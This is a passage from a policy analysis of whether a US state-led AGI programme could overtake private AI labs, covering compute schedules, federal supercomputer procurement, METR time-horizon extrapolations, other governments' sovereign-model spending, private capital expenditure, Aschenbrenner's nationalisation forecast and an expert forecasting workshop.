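Berg and Ho's best evidence that construction needn't be slow is xAI's Colossus, which was built in four months. The company put the cluster in a disused factory in Memphis, so it didn't have to construct a new building first. A government could do the same, but one cluster built by a company in an unusual hurry shows what is possible rather than what a federal agency would normally manage. Colossus is also weak evidence about power, which Berg and Ho themselves expect to be much harder to speed up than the rest of a cluster.

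Berg and Ho caution that developers don't go straight from one size of model to another 500 times larger. They train smaller versions, see what goes wrong, change the settings and try again at a larger size. Some faults appear only when thousands more chips have to work together, so a team can't find them all in advance by running many small experiments side by side. Developers need the result of each large trial to set up the next one. Extra chips make each trial shorter, but people still have to work out why it failed. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time, and much more human effort, to train than expected.

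The industry's record suggests that the schedule would have been demanding. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and xAI released Grok 3, which used about 19 times as much compute, nearly two years later. The national project would have had to increase compute 500-fold in about two and a half years. That is slightly more than two successive 19-fold increases in little more time than the industry took for one.

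Their analysis also assumes ample investment and political support, so it leaves out the time the government would need to settle the legal questions and funding. It assumes a continued supply of chips too, though Berg and Ho acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, which might finally persuade Washington to start a national project, could also cut off Nvidia's supply.

### What is left of the 2027 date

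A hundred-day run would have to start by late September 2027 to finish by the end of that year. That is less than ten months away, and there is no sign that the United States has begun such a project. The Genesis Mission took eight months just to launch its funding. The United States could now meet that date only if, almost immediately, the government seized chips that companies already have running or the companies volunteered to pool them, and if the trial runs then worked the first time.

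The full project doesn't survive a later start very well either. Suppose it began in December 2026 with the same share of GDP and the same 30 months that Berg and Ho had from July 2025. It would finish in mid-2029. Chips improve by 30% a year per dollar in their calculation, so the money would buy about 45% more compute than before, enough for a run of about 1.7 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But at fourfold growth a year from Grok 3, the largest private run would by then be about 1.6 × 10²⁹. The government would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to draw level. (Private growth may slow down, of course, and then the project would look better.)

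The estimate of the gain from pooling is more reliable, because it depends on how the chips are divided among developers and not on the date. By Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, combining the chips of the five largest American developers would have given a project 3.5 times as many as OpenAI had alone, equivalent to about 11 months of fourfold annual growth. The gain would be smaller compared with a developer that had more chips than OpenAI, or if some of the pooled chips had to keep serving customers.

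A more modest version of Berg and Ho's argument still holds. The government could still get a training run perhaps a year early by making companies work together. It has largely lost the chance to do so by outspending them, because the four biggest spenders' forecast spending for 2026 is well over twice the yearly budget in the original plan.

### Federal supercomputers and private clusters

The government knows how to buy very large computers, but it usually does so slowly. In April 2018, the Department of Energy asked for bids on the generation of machines that included Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Frontier was working by May 2022, four years later, when it reached the top of the world supercomputer ranking. Regular scientific use began in about April 2023, five years after the request for bids.

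Frontier's time is much longer than the four months for Colossus, but it is counted from an earlier point. It includes the competition for the contract and the development of chips that didn't exist when the department asked for bids, whereas the figure for Colossus covers only construction, with chips that Nvidia was already selling. Publicly funded machines also tend to open in stages. Horizon, a new computer at the University of Texas that the National Science Foundation paid for, opened to early users in November 2026, according to *Horizon Opens to Early Users* (Yarbrough, 2026). A private laboratory can use a cluster for its own model as soon as enough of it is running.

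The Department of Energy has recently moved much faster. By late October 2025 it had arranged a new supercomputer and an AI cluster for Oak Ridge and ordered two more machines for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox*. The Oak Ridge AI cluster, called Lux, was live by 20 November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). Lux took about 13 months from announcement to opening, far less time than Frontier. It is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chip designer AMD, and it entered the world ranking at number 14 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

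The plan for Argonne was faster still. Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA select partners for AI supercomputers* (2025) said that construction would begin immediately. Marshall's *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (2025) said that the smaller machine, Equinox, which has 10,000 Nvidia chips, was due in the first half of 2026, at most eight months after the announcement. Equinox may have missed that date, because Amir's article calls Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. But the department may not count Equinox as part of the mission.

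Several things made these schedules possible. The machines went to laboratories that already house supercomputers, and they use chips from the companies' current ranges. Argonne also added three smaller systems through an existing partnership with Nvidia, HPE and World Wide Technology, according to the laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Under its agreement with Oracle and Nvidia, researchers were to get some computing immediately, while the companies built the new machines. Nvidia describes a "new public-private partnership model" for Solstice, the larger of the Argonne pair, that includes industry investment and use. If companies pay for part of a computer, the department needs less money from Congress before it can start, but it has to share the machine. Purchasing rules normally slow these deals down.

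The department has also obtained computing power without building anything. In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others contributed $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits to the Genesis Mission's consortium, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Credits suit a programme of many modest projects, and the mission had 297 projects in its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026).

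None of this is on the scale of a frontier programme. Solstice will have 100,000 Blackwell chips. Even if each counts as three H100s, that is less than a tenth of the 3.2 million H100-equivalents in the cheapest budget above. The partnerships show that the government can buy a computer in about a year when the supplier has chips to sell and the laboratory has somewhere to put them, but not that it could buy two gigawatts of chips as quickly, let alone 17.

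### A two-year start, worked through

Suppose a new programme needs eight months to get its money, as the Genesis Mission did, and then 16 months to build its first large cluster. It would then begin its first big training run two years after the president announced the programme. How far will the private companies have advanced by then?

One way to quantify this is the "time horizon" measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task in a set takes a skilled person, mostly by paying people to do them. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%. It measures how difficult a task the model can manage, and the model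 usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as improving fast and becoming harder to measure. This example assumes that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a little faster than the four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's earlier chart. If that pace held for two years, the horizon would double about 6.7 times, growing roughly 100-fold. Models that began with eight-hour tasks would reach 800-hour tasks, about five months of full-time work, before the programme had trained anything large.

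The hundredfold figure is sensitive to the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the calculation treated uncertainty about the human times. Over two years, a 10% change in either direction would turn the hundredfold increase into anything from 67-fold to 170-fold. The slower trend that METR (2026) reports for 2019 to 2025, a doubling about every seven months, would give only an 11-fold increase.

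The number also rests on less evidence than its precision suggests. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 set that took eight hours or more, only five had been timed with people doing them, and the other times were estimates. Most of the tasks are self-contained software problems with answers that a computer can check. METR's human testers are as unfamiliar with the tasks as a new hire would be, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do what an experienced employee does in a day. The models did worse when METR tried tasks that need more judgment. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

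*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation from METR's chart gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's own central estimate for real research work, which would be about 12 minutes. This gap alone wouldn't matter much here, because a hundredfold increase is the same proportional gain from any starting point. But Naam also finds that the real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If so, a two-year delay would set a programme back less than the benchmark suggests.

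The calculation shows that two years is a very long time to spend starting up in this field. It doesn't show that private models would be a hundred times more capable, or that the programme would be a hundredfold behind when it opened. Its researchers could use the latest public models, but not the unreleased models or the training methods that companies keep to themselves.

If the state took over an existing laboratory, the programme would lose only the time during which the takeover slowed the work. The laboratory already has chips, staff and experiments under way, and it would keep improving its models while Congress and lawyers debated the takeover. The table applies both doubling times to three delays.

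| Delay | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months: a takeover that briefly disrupts the work | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 months: all staff stop and wait for top-secret clearance | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 24 months: a new programme gets its money, then builds | 100 times | 11 times |

Taking over an existing company would also give the government tools that a new laboratory would have to recreate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and Newsroom America reports the finding as possibly a factor of two. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A government that took over Anthropic would own that information,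 which a new state laboratory would lack, but it would still need enough of the researchers to stay and use it.

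## What have other governments paid to build their own models?

A new American state laboratory would start well behind the companies, and several other governments have started from much the same position. The models they have produced so far cost a tiny fraction of the budgets above, though some newer plans run to billions of dollars.

### Switzerland and Singapore: public institutions build the model

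Apertus is an open language model from two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its technical report, *Apertus* (2025), acknowledges a grant of time on the centre's supercomputer, Alps. In *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues write that the launch of Alps, with its 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, prompted the project. Some of these researchers led the work on Apertus or its Singaporean counterpart, so they know the projects well but aren't neutral about them.

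The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, used more than three times as much compute, and Grok 3, released seven months earlier, used about 60 times as much. Compute is only a rough guide to quality, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of it, but a 60-fold gap is hard to make up with better methods.

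The Apertus training run used 4,096 chips for about 6 million chip-hours, or 61 days without a break. Lu and colleagues don't give its cost, but two other models in their comparison, DeepSeek V3 and Olmo 3.1, cost about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the Apertus run would have cost about $12 million. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run, which would bring the total to between $14 million and $48 million. These figures exclude salaries and treat the Alps supercomputer as rented, although the public had already paid for it.

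*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes technical support from two private companies, HPE and Nvidia, as "instrumental" to the project's success.

Singapore started the same way but later changed its approach. Its government-funded SEA-LION project began in late 2022, mainly so that the country would have people who knew how to train a language model. The first version, released in late 2023, consisted of two small models trained from scratch. By the time of the second version, better open models were available with permissive licences, and the frontier had moved too far ahead for a government team with limited legally usable data to keep up. The team therefore took other developers' models and trained them further on Southeast Asian languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao.

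Training the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION, which was built on Meta's Llama, took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at the same $2 rate. Meta had already spent about 6.4 million chip-hours training a Llama model of that size, so Singapore got a large model that handles its region's languages for around an eightieth of what the Apertus run cost. The next version was smaller, at 27 billion parameters, because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run.

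### South Korea: companies compete for public chips

South Korea launched a more ambitious project in June 2025, a contest to build a home-grown model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best. Fifteen groups of companies applied and the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. Every six months or so, judges would eliminate the weakest group and move its resources to the others.

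The five consortia were to share 200 billion won (about $150 million) of support, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the contest's total public budget at about $350 million. In the first round, the government rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100s from two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, for the other three to use. It also spent about $45 million on data such as books, news articles and broadcasts. It offered each team $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

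The South Korean government's cost of renting AI chips has risen. Asiae's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs* puts the cost of 1,000 chips for one team at 31 billion won for the second half of 2025. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026) reports that a year later, officials expected to pay about 40 billion won per team for the same number of chips over six months. The later chips are Nvidia B200s, and part of the increase may come from a difference in chip models.

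The second round, which ended in August 2026, produced the contest's best result and its most disputed decision, the elimination of the start-up that achieved it. Motif Technologies, which had joined after the first round, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined benchmark, placing its model tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31 (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Kan and colleagues call Motif 3 the best open model from outside China. Motif had fewer than 30 people and 768 Nvidia B200 GPUs, and Kan and colleagues estimate that all the compute for the model, including experiments, cost about $15 million.

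The government then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Motif came last in the expert reviews and the user tests. Officials said its model was less usable and less widely applicable than its rivals'. Kan and colleagues object that the user tests weren't blind, so famous names may have had an advantage, and that the experts were marking vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Some people suspected Motif of tuning its model to the benchmark, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation.

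The decision is defensible if the aim was a model that Korean businesses and agencies would use, because SK Telecom already had large commercial deployments, but much less so if the aim was to get close to the frontier. The contest had both aims, and a third, which was independence from foreign technology. Naver had already been eliminated on that third ground in the first round, for using image and audio components from the Chinese company Alibaba.

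### Korea's second attempt

The 95% target soon looked out of reach. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that officials acknowledged the competition had changed, particularly after Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. The contest will continue, with two finalists due in February 2027, but its focus is shifting to models for particular industries. A separate "frontier AI" project is due to begin in March 2027.

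South Korea's new project will no longer spread chips among rivals. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said the contestants themselves had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would need a pooled effort (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The government will buy shares instead of giving grants so the public can share in any returns, and the companies must also bring in private money. Even so, the stated goal is to compete with the leading Chinese open models, not the best American ones.

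South Korea's parliament passed the budget on 2 December 2026, with 4.6 trillion won (about $3.4 billion) for chips, data and talent (박, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*). The proposal behind it included 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won (nearly $600 million) for about a trillion tokens of high-quality data (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*). Apertus trained on fifteen times as many tokens.

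The chips work out at about $285,000 each. At the American prices used in the budget above ($44 billion per gigawatt, with 1.6 million H100-equivalents in each), that would buy about ten H100-equivalents. If each Vera Rubin chip can do roughly as much as ten H100s, the Korean cluster would equal 100,000 H100s, and a 100-day run on it would reach about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than twice the size of Grok 3's run. With private compute growing fourfold a year, the largest runs would have passed that level in mid-2025, about two years before a Korean run could finish.

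Private money could shorten the lag. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has faced questions in parliament about a plan to raise 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion from investors, according to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. If the companies spent all 11 trillion on chips, the run would be nearly four times larger and the lag would shrink to about a year. But an opposition lawmaker objected that a company with so much capital could give a few insiders exclusive favours, and that businesses might feel pressure to invest. Bae replied that the ministry had switched to an open call and share purchases to avoid favouritism, since 10,000 chips is ten times what each contestant gets now. In October the government still hadn't decided whether to set up a special company.

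### The European Union: paying for computers

The European Union is subsidising computing infrastructure and leaving others to build the models. On 30 July 2026 it invited companies to bid to build seven "AI gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. It is offering €10 billion ($11.4 billion) of public money and hopes private investors will add another €20 billion, as McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*.

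The €10 billion includes matching funds from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Only about €1 billion of the full €30 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened, and the chips will be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

Even the full $34 billion Europe envisages looks too small for seven sites with 100,000 chips each. It works out at about $49,000 per chip, including the chip's share of the building and power supply. If each chip counts as three H100s, as Blackwell chips did in the comparison with Argonne's Solstice, the sites would hold 2.1 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $58 billion at the American prices above. The builders would have to find more money, buy weaker chips or open with fewer of them. Running the sites will also be expensive,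 because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times what it does in the United States or China.

If the sites open at full size, together they would have somewhat more compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. But that compute would be split among seven sites and many users, and no single team could count on most of it for a training run.

Advocates of a "CERN for AI" want a shared European public laboratory, modelled on the physics centre near Geneva, that would employ its own researchers and train its own models. The gigafactory call doesn't fund such a laboratory. As a rough guide to the cost, the smallest of the three budgets above was $27 billion a year, more than twice all the public money in the gigafactory plan.

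### China: investing alongside private companies

In 2025, China set up a twenty-year state investment fund of a trillion yuan ($138 billion) whose targets include frontier AI, according to Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. The essay argues for an American AGI consortium, and a large Chinese figure supports that argument. The fund is a "guidance fund", which uses state money to attract other investors, so the trillion yuan may include money that doesn't come from the central government.

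A trillion yuan spread over twenty years is about $7 billion a year. The four biggest American spenders were forecast to put nearly a hundred times as much into AI infrastructure in 2026. China could spend most of the fund early, and it has other ways to help its companies, such as cheap power and local subsidies.

The models that first made Chinese AI look competitive came before the fund. DeepSeek, a private company, released its V3 model in December 2024. The final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s and cost about $5.6 million, less than half of the estimate for Apertus. DeepSeek saved compute with a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token, whereas Apertus uses all of its parameters.

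### What the money bought

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Who trains the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, Apertus | About $12 million for the final run, at rental prices | 4,096 | Public universities and a public supercomputing centre | Open model with about a sixtieth of Grok 3's compute |
| Singapore, SEA-LION (70 billion parameters) | About $150,000 for further training, at rental prices | 192 | A state-backed research team | Adapted version of Llama |
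| South Korea, contest | About $350 million in total | About 1,000 per team in late 2026 | Competing companies | Best model ranked tenth in the world, then eliminated |
| South Korea, frontier project | $3.4 billion budgeted for 2027 | 10,000 planned | Companies still to be chosen | None yet |
| EU gigafactories | €10 billion planned | At least 700,000 planned | Whoever uses the sites | Computers only, none built yet |
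| China, guidance fund | Up to $138 billion over 20 years | No set number | Companies it invests in | No model of its own |

None of these governments has reached the frontier by building its own models. The closest any of them came was Motif's tenth place, which a private start-up achieved with chips the government had lent it.

Apertus and SEA-LION are the closest to state-led in the sense used here, since public institutions decided to train the models and have the finished models. They are also the cheapest programmes in the table. Korea's contest falls short of the definition. The government can get a copy of any contestant's model, because the rules require teams to release them openly, but its only power over training is to take back its chips. Motif can continue if it finds other chips, though Kan and colleagues think it may have to leave the country to do so.

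Larger programmes rely more on private money. Investors would supply about two-thirds of the funds for both the EU's gigafactories and Korea's frontier project. Korea, Switzerland and Singapore all trained on Nvidia chips. The United States would have an easier time getting these chips, because Nvidia is an American company.

A lack of money explains some of the gap with the frontier. The whole Korean contest cost a little over 1% of one year's spending in the smallest American budget above, so we can't judge from it how a programme with a hundred times the money would do. The decision to drop Motif is more worrying for supporters of state leadership, because a bigger budget wouldn't have changed the scoring.

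## Will private firms get there first without the state?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the American companies that these governments are trying to catch, together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (lasting assets such as chips, buildings and power plants) in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In those three months they spent more than a state-led programme would spend in two years on the middle budget above.

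Private developers also have the chips, the researchers, the customers and a head start. If nothing gets in their way, one of them will very probably build AGI before any government does. But they could run short of money or electricity, and the government could take over the work before they finish.

### Money, chips and customers

The four companies' spending and forecasts, in billions of dollars, are as follows. Microsoft's quarterly figure comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and the rest come from Fitzgerald.

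| | Spent in the third quarter | Forecast for 2026, as of January | Forecast for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| **Total** | **210** | **over 640** | **720–740** |

The $650 billion forecast that TechRadar reported earlier in the year was therefore too low. The new total is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year. Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

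These totals overstate what the companies spend on AI in the United States. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion, or 65% (Fitzgerald gives 73%, which doesn't match those figures). The rest includes warehouses and delivery. The totals also cover data centres in other countries. Even if only half of the 2026 spending went on AI in the United States, that would be about $365 billion, more than four times the middle budget for a state-led programme and nearly as much as the high budget.

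Much of this money pays for computers that serve customers, and AGI may not be the main reason for spending it. Fitzgerald counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when it reports its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet. That doesn't weaken the companies' position much, because the same chips can train models.

At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers already had access to nearly twice as much compute as the smallest state budget above would buy in three years. They would also keep improving their models during the about two years a new state laboratory would need to start up.

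Customers may be the hardest advantage for a government to copy. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's grew by 48%. Companies with such customers can pay for their next cluster partly out of sales, whereas a state laboratory would have to ask Congress for the money.

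### What would happen if investors lost confidence?

The customers don't yet cover all the costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit in the second, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. Its operating costs were therefore about $17.5 billion, slightly more than in the whole first half of the year. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. (Its net loss for the first nine months was a startling $104 billion, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to its financing.)

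Anthropic has also promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, of which $70 billion is due within 12 months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments for compute. Whether Anthropic can pay depends on how fast its revenue grows. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over the next year. Pay and other costs came to $8 billion in the first half of 2026, or $16 billion a year at that rate. Together with the $70 billion, Anthropic would have to pay at least $86 billion, leaving a gap of $18 billion for investors to fill.

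Continued growth would close that gap quickly. If revenue rose by 20% a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $110 billion over the year. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47%, it would take in $195 billion. But growth is already slowing, down from 144% in the second quarter, and the remaining $825 billion of commitments falls due after the first year.

The four big companies have more room to spend, though less than they had a year ago. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the year. Amazon's went from plus $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. To spend a trillion dollars in 2027, the four would need at least $200 billion more than their businesses now generate, which they could earn, borrow or take from savings. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts that the company could fund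 its plan.

Investors have started to object. Chittum reports that Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value on 29 October 2026, when its shares fell almost 13% in the worst trading day in the company's history. The loss was larger than a year's spending in the most expensive state-led budget above. A fall in the share price takes no cash out of the company, but it makes new shares a worse way to raise money and puts executives under pressure to spend less.

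A deeper fall would probably hurt developers such as Anthropic before it hurt the cloud companies, because developers depend more on new investment. The trouble could then spread to the firms that rent them chips. Anthropic has long leases on Google's chips. The long-term obligations of Alphabet, Google's parent, include $924 billion in purchase commitments and another $152 billion that includes leases that haven't started. These contracts would keep some spending going after a crash, but would also leave companies paying for computers that their customers no longer wanted.

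Even a severe crash wouldn't put the state in the lead by itself. The chips already in data centres would still work, and whoever owned them could go on training models. A crash could, however, slow private growth enough for a state-led programme to catch up, and make chips and turbines easier for the government to buy. But the government would have to decide to start that programme just as investors were concluding that AI wasn't worth the money.

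### Power and permits

Some delays have nothing to do with money. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering computing capacity, even though its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. Deliveries of gas turbines and large transformers are just as hard to speed up, as Saville's estimates showed.

Companies can also build their own power plants, but they need permits from several levels of government. The private lead therefore depends partly on officials who could delay them. So far the White House has tried to speed up federal permits.

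A state-led programme would face the same shortages, unless the government chose to put its own orders ahead of the companies' and so hold them back. Power shortages are therefore a good reason to expect AGI later, but a weaker reason to expect the government to build it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a takeover

Whether private firms will lead is a separate question from whether they should. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against state control, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues for state ownership. Both are about what should happen, and either could be right without affecting what actually happens.

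Aschenbrenner strongly favours a government project, but in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he describes his main claim as a forecast. He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would be decisive in war, and that no government would leave it to a start-up. Officials would want to put it under a military chain of command and protect it from Chinese spies, and he thinks a private company probably couldn't provide that protection alone.

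He expected alarm in Washington to build in steps. By 2025 or 2026, AI would earn big technology companies more than $100 billion a year. Frightening demonstrations would follow, such as AI that helps novices make biological weapons or breaks into critical systems. Officials might discover that Chinese agents had infiltrated the laboratories. The mood would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and the project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

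The companies might survive a state-led programme. Aschenbrenner thought outright nationalisation was possible but expected something closer to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the laboratories and the cloud companies. He expected the laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily.

He responds to the objection that Washington is too slow by arguing that it is always slow at first. In February 2020 officials were still playing down Covid, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had voted to spend more than 10% of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full project began only in December 1941.

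### Is AGI more like a bomb or like electricity?

Even if AI improves enormously and armies need it, a government project may not follow. Electricity was just as important, and every tank and missile depends on it, but private firms did most of the work of developing it, and the armed forces buy it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computing. If military importance were enough to cause a Manhattan Project, there would have been many more of them.

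Governments rarely need to control a whole industry to keep a military secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls so much of the supply chain. A stealth bomber, by contrast, uses ordinary electricity and many ordinary parts, and its secrets are in the last few stages of design and assembly. On this view, the Pentagon could buy a commercially available AI model, add its own data and software, and keep only those additions secret.

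So the disagreement is largely about how much work remains after a company finishes training a model. The state can be an ordinary customer if the model is a raw material, but it has a strong reason to control the model from the start if it is close to a finished weapon. The raw-material view was easier to hold in 2024. By Aschenbrenner's figures, GPT-4 could solve about 2% of the problems in a test of real software work on its own, and 14–23% with another company's software built around it. Models now handle software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so buyers have less to add.

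Another weakness of the comparison with electricity is that an AI model, unlike a country's electricity industry, can be stolen by copying a file. A thief who copied the model's weights would have most of what the developer had spent billions to make. That is a good argument for guarding the weights closely, but it doesn't settle who should own them, since defence contractors already keep secrets on private premises.

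### What had happened by December 2026

Aschenbrenner has been right about much of the build-up. Anthropic's revenue is running at $68 billion a year, so his figure of $100 billion for the industry looks about right. He was also right that intelligence officials would get involved. Carter reported that the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force. There has also been something at least close to the kind of demonstration Aschenbrenner had in mind. In early December, the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

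The government hasn't responded as he expected. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes the September accord between the White House and the industry as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. In June, President Trump talked about a public "partnership" in AI companies, which *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports as support for partial government ownership. A shareholding wouldn't by itself let officials start or stop training. There is no sign that the labs have merged, that their researchers have moved to a secure site or that Congress has approved trillions of dollars.

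But the government now regulates AI companies as well as buying from them. Hashim and colleagues say the administration's current approach in effect requires companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Super Intelligence Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This counts against the idea that Washington will treat AI as one more industrial material, since officials don't approve each batch of steel before the mill sells it.

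Three bills in Congress would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let a body in the Commerce Department limit how fast a company's models improve and what resources go into developing them. That comes close to control over when training starts and stops, the first half of the definition of a state-led programme. The bill does not meet the second half, which requires the government to have its own copy of the model, because it would only let officials block a release. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, or in mid-2028 even if Congress passed it immediately.

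It is too early to call Aschenbrenner's forecast wrong, since it has two years left to run, until 2028, and his own examples show how suddenly governments can act. Whether it comes true also depends on what counts as "some form of government AGI project". If heavy supervision by security officials is enough, the forecast may already be coming true. On the stricter definition, the United States has no such project, and the bills before Congress wouldn't create one.

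### The 2025 forecasting workshop

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* gives the most careful estimate of how likely a state-led success is. The organisers listed 82 possible participants and invited 26, of whom 11 came. The five policy experts among them included people who had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies.

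The group met online for three hours and used the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). After training in forecasting, each person privately wrote down a probability and the reasons for it. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, looked at data on past inventions, discussed their disagreements and gave a final number. Unlike some similar methods, IDEA doesn't push people towards a consensus, and the organisers averaged the final numbers.

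Participants gave an average chance of 34% that a state-led project builds the first system to speed up AI research tenfold (AIR-10), assuming that it arrives in the United States by the end of 2035. The policy experts averaged 40% and the professional forecasters 28%. That difference is weak evidence that the two groups disagree, because they are so small that one expert changing their estimate by 30 points would shift the experts' average by six.

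Each participant also gave a 90% interval around their probability, and these intervals averaged 11% to 61%. The organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range in which that forecaster's answer would probably fall. The 50-point range means that participants thought better information could change their minds a great deal.

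The 34% divides among the five forms of state-led project like this:

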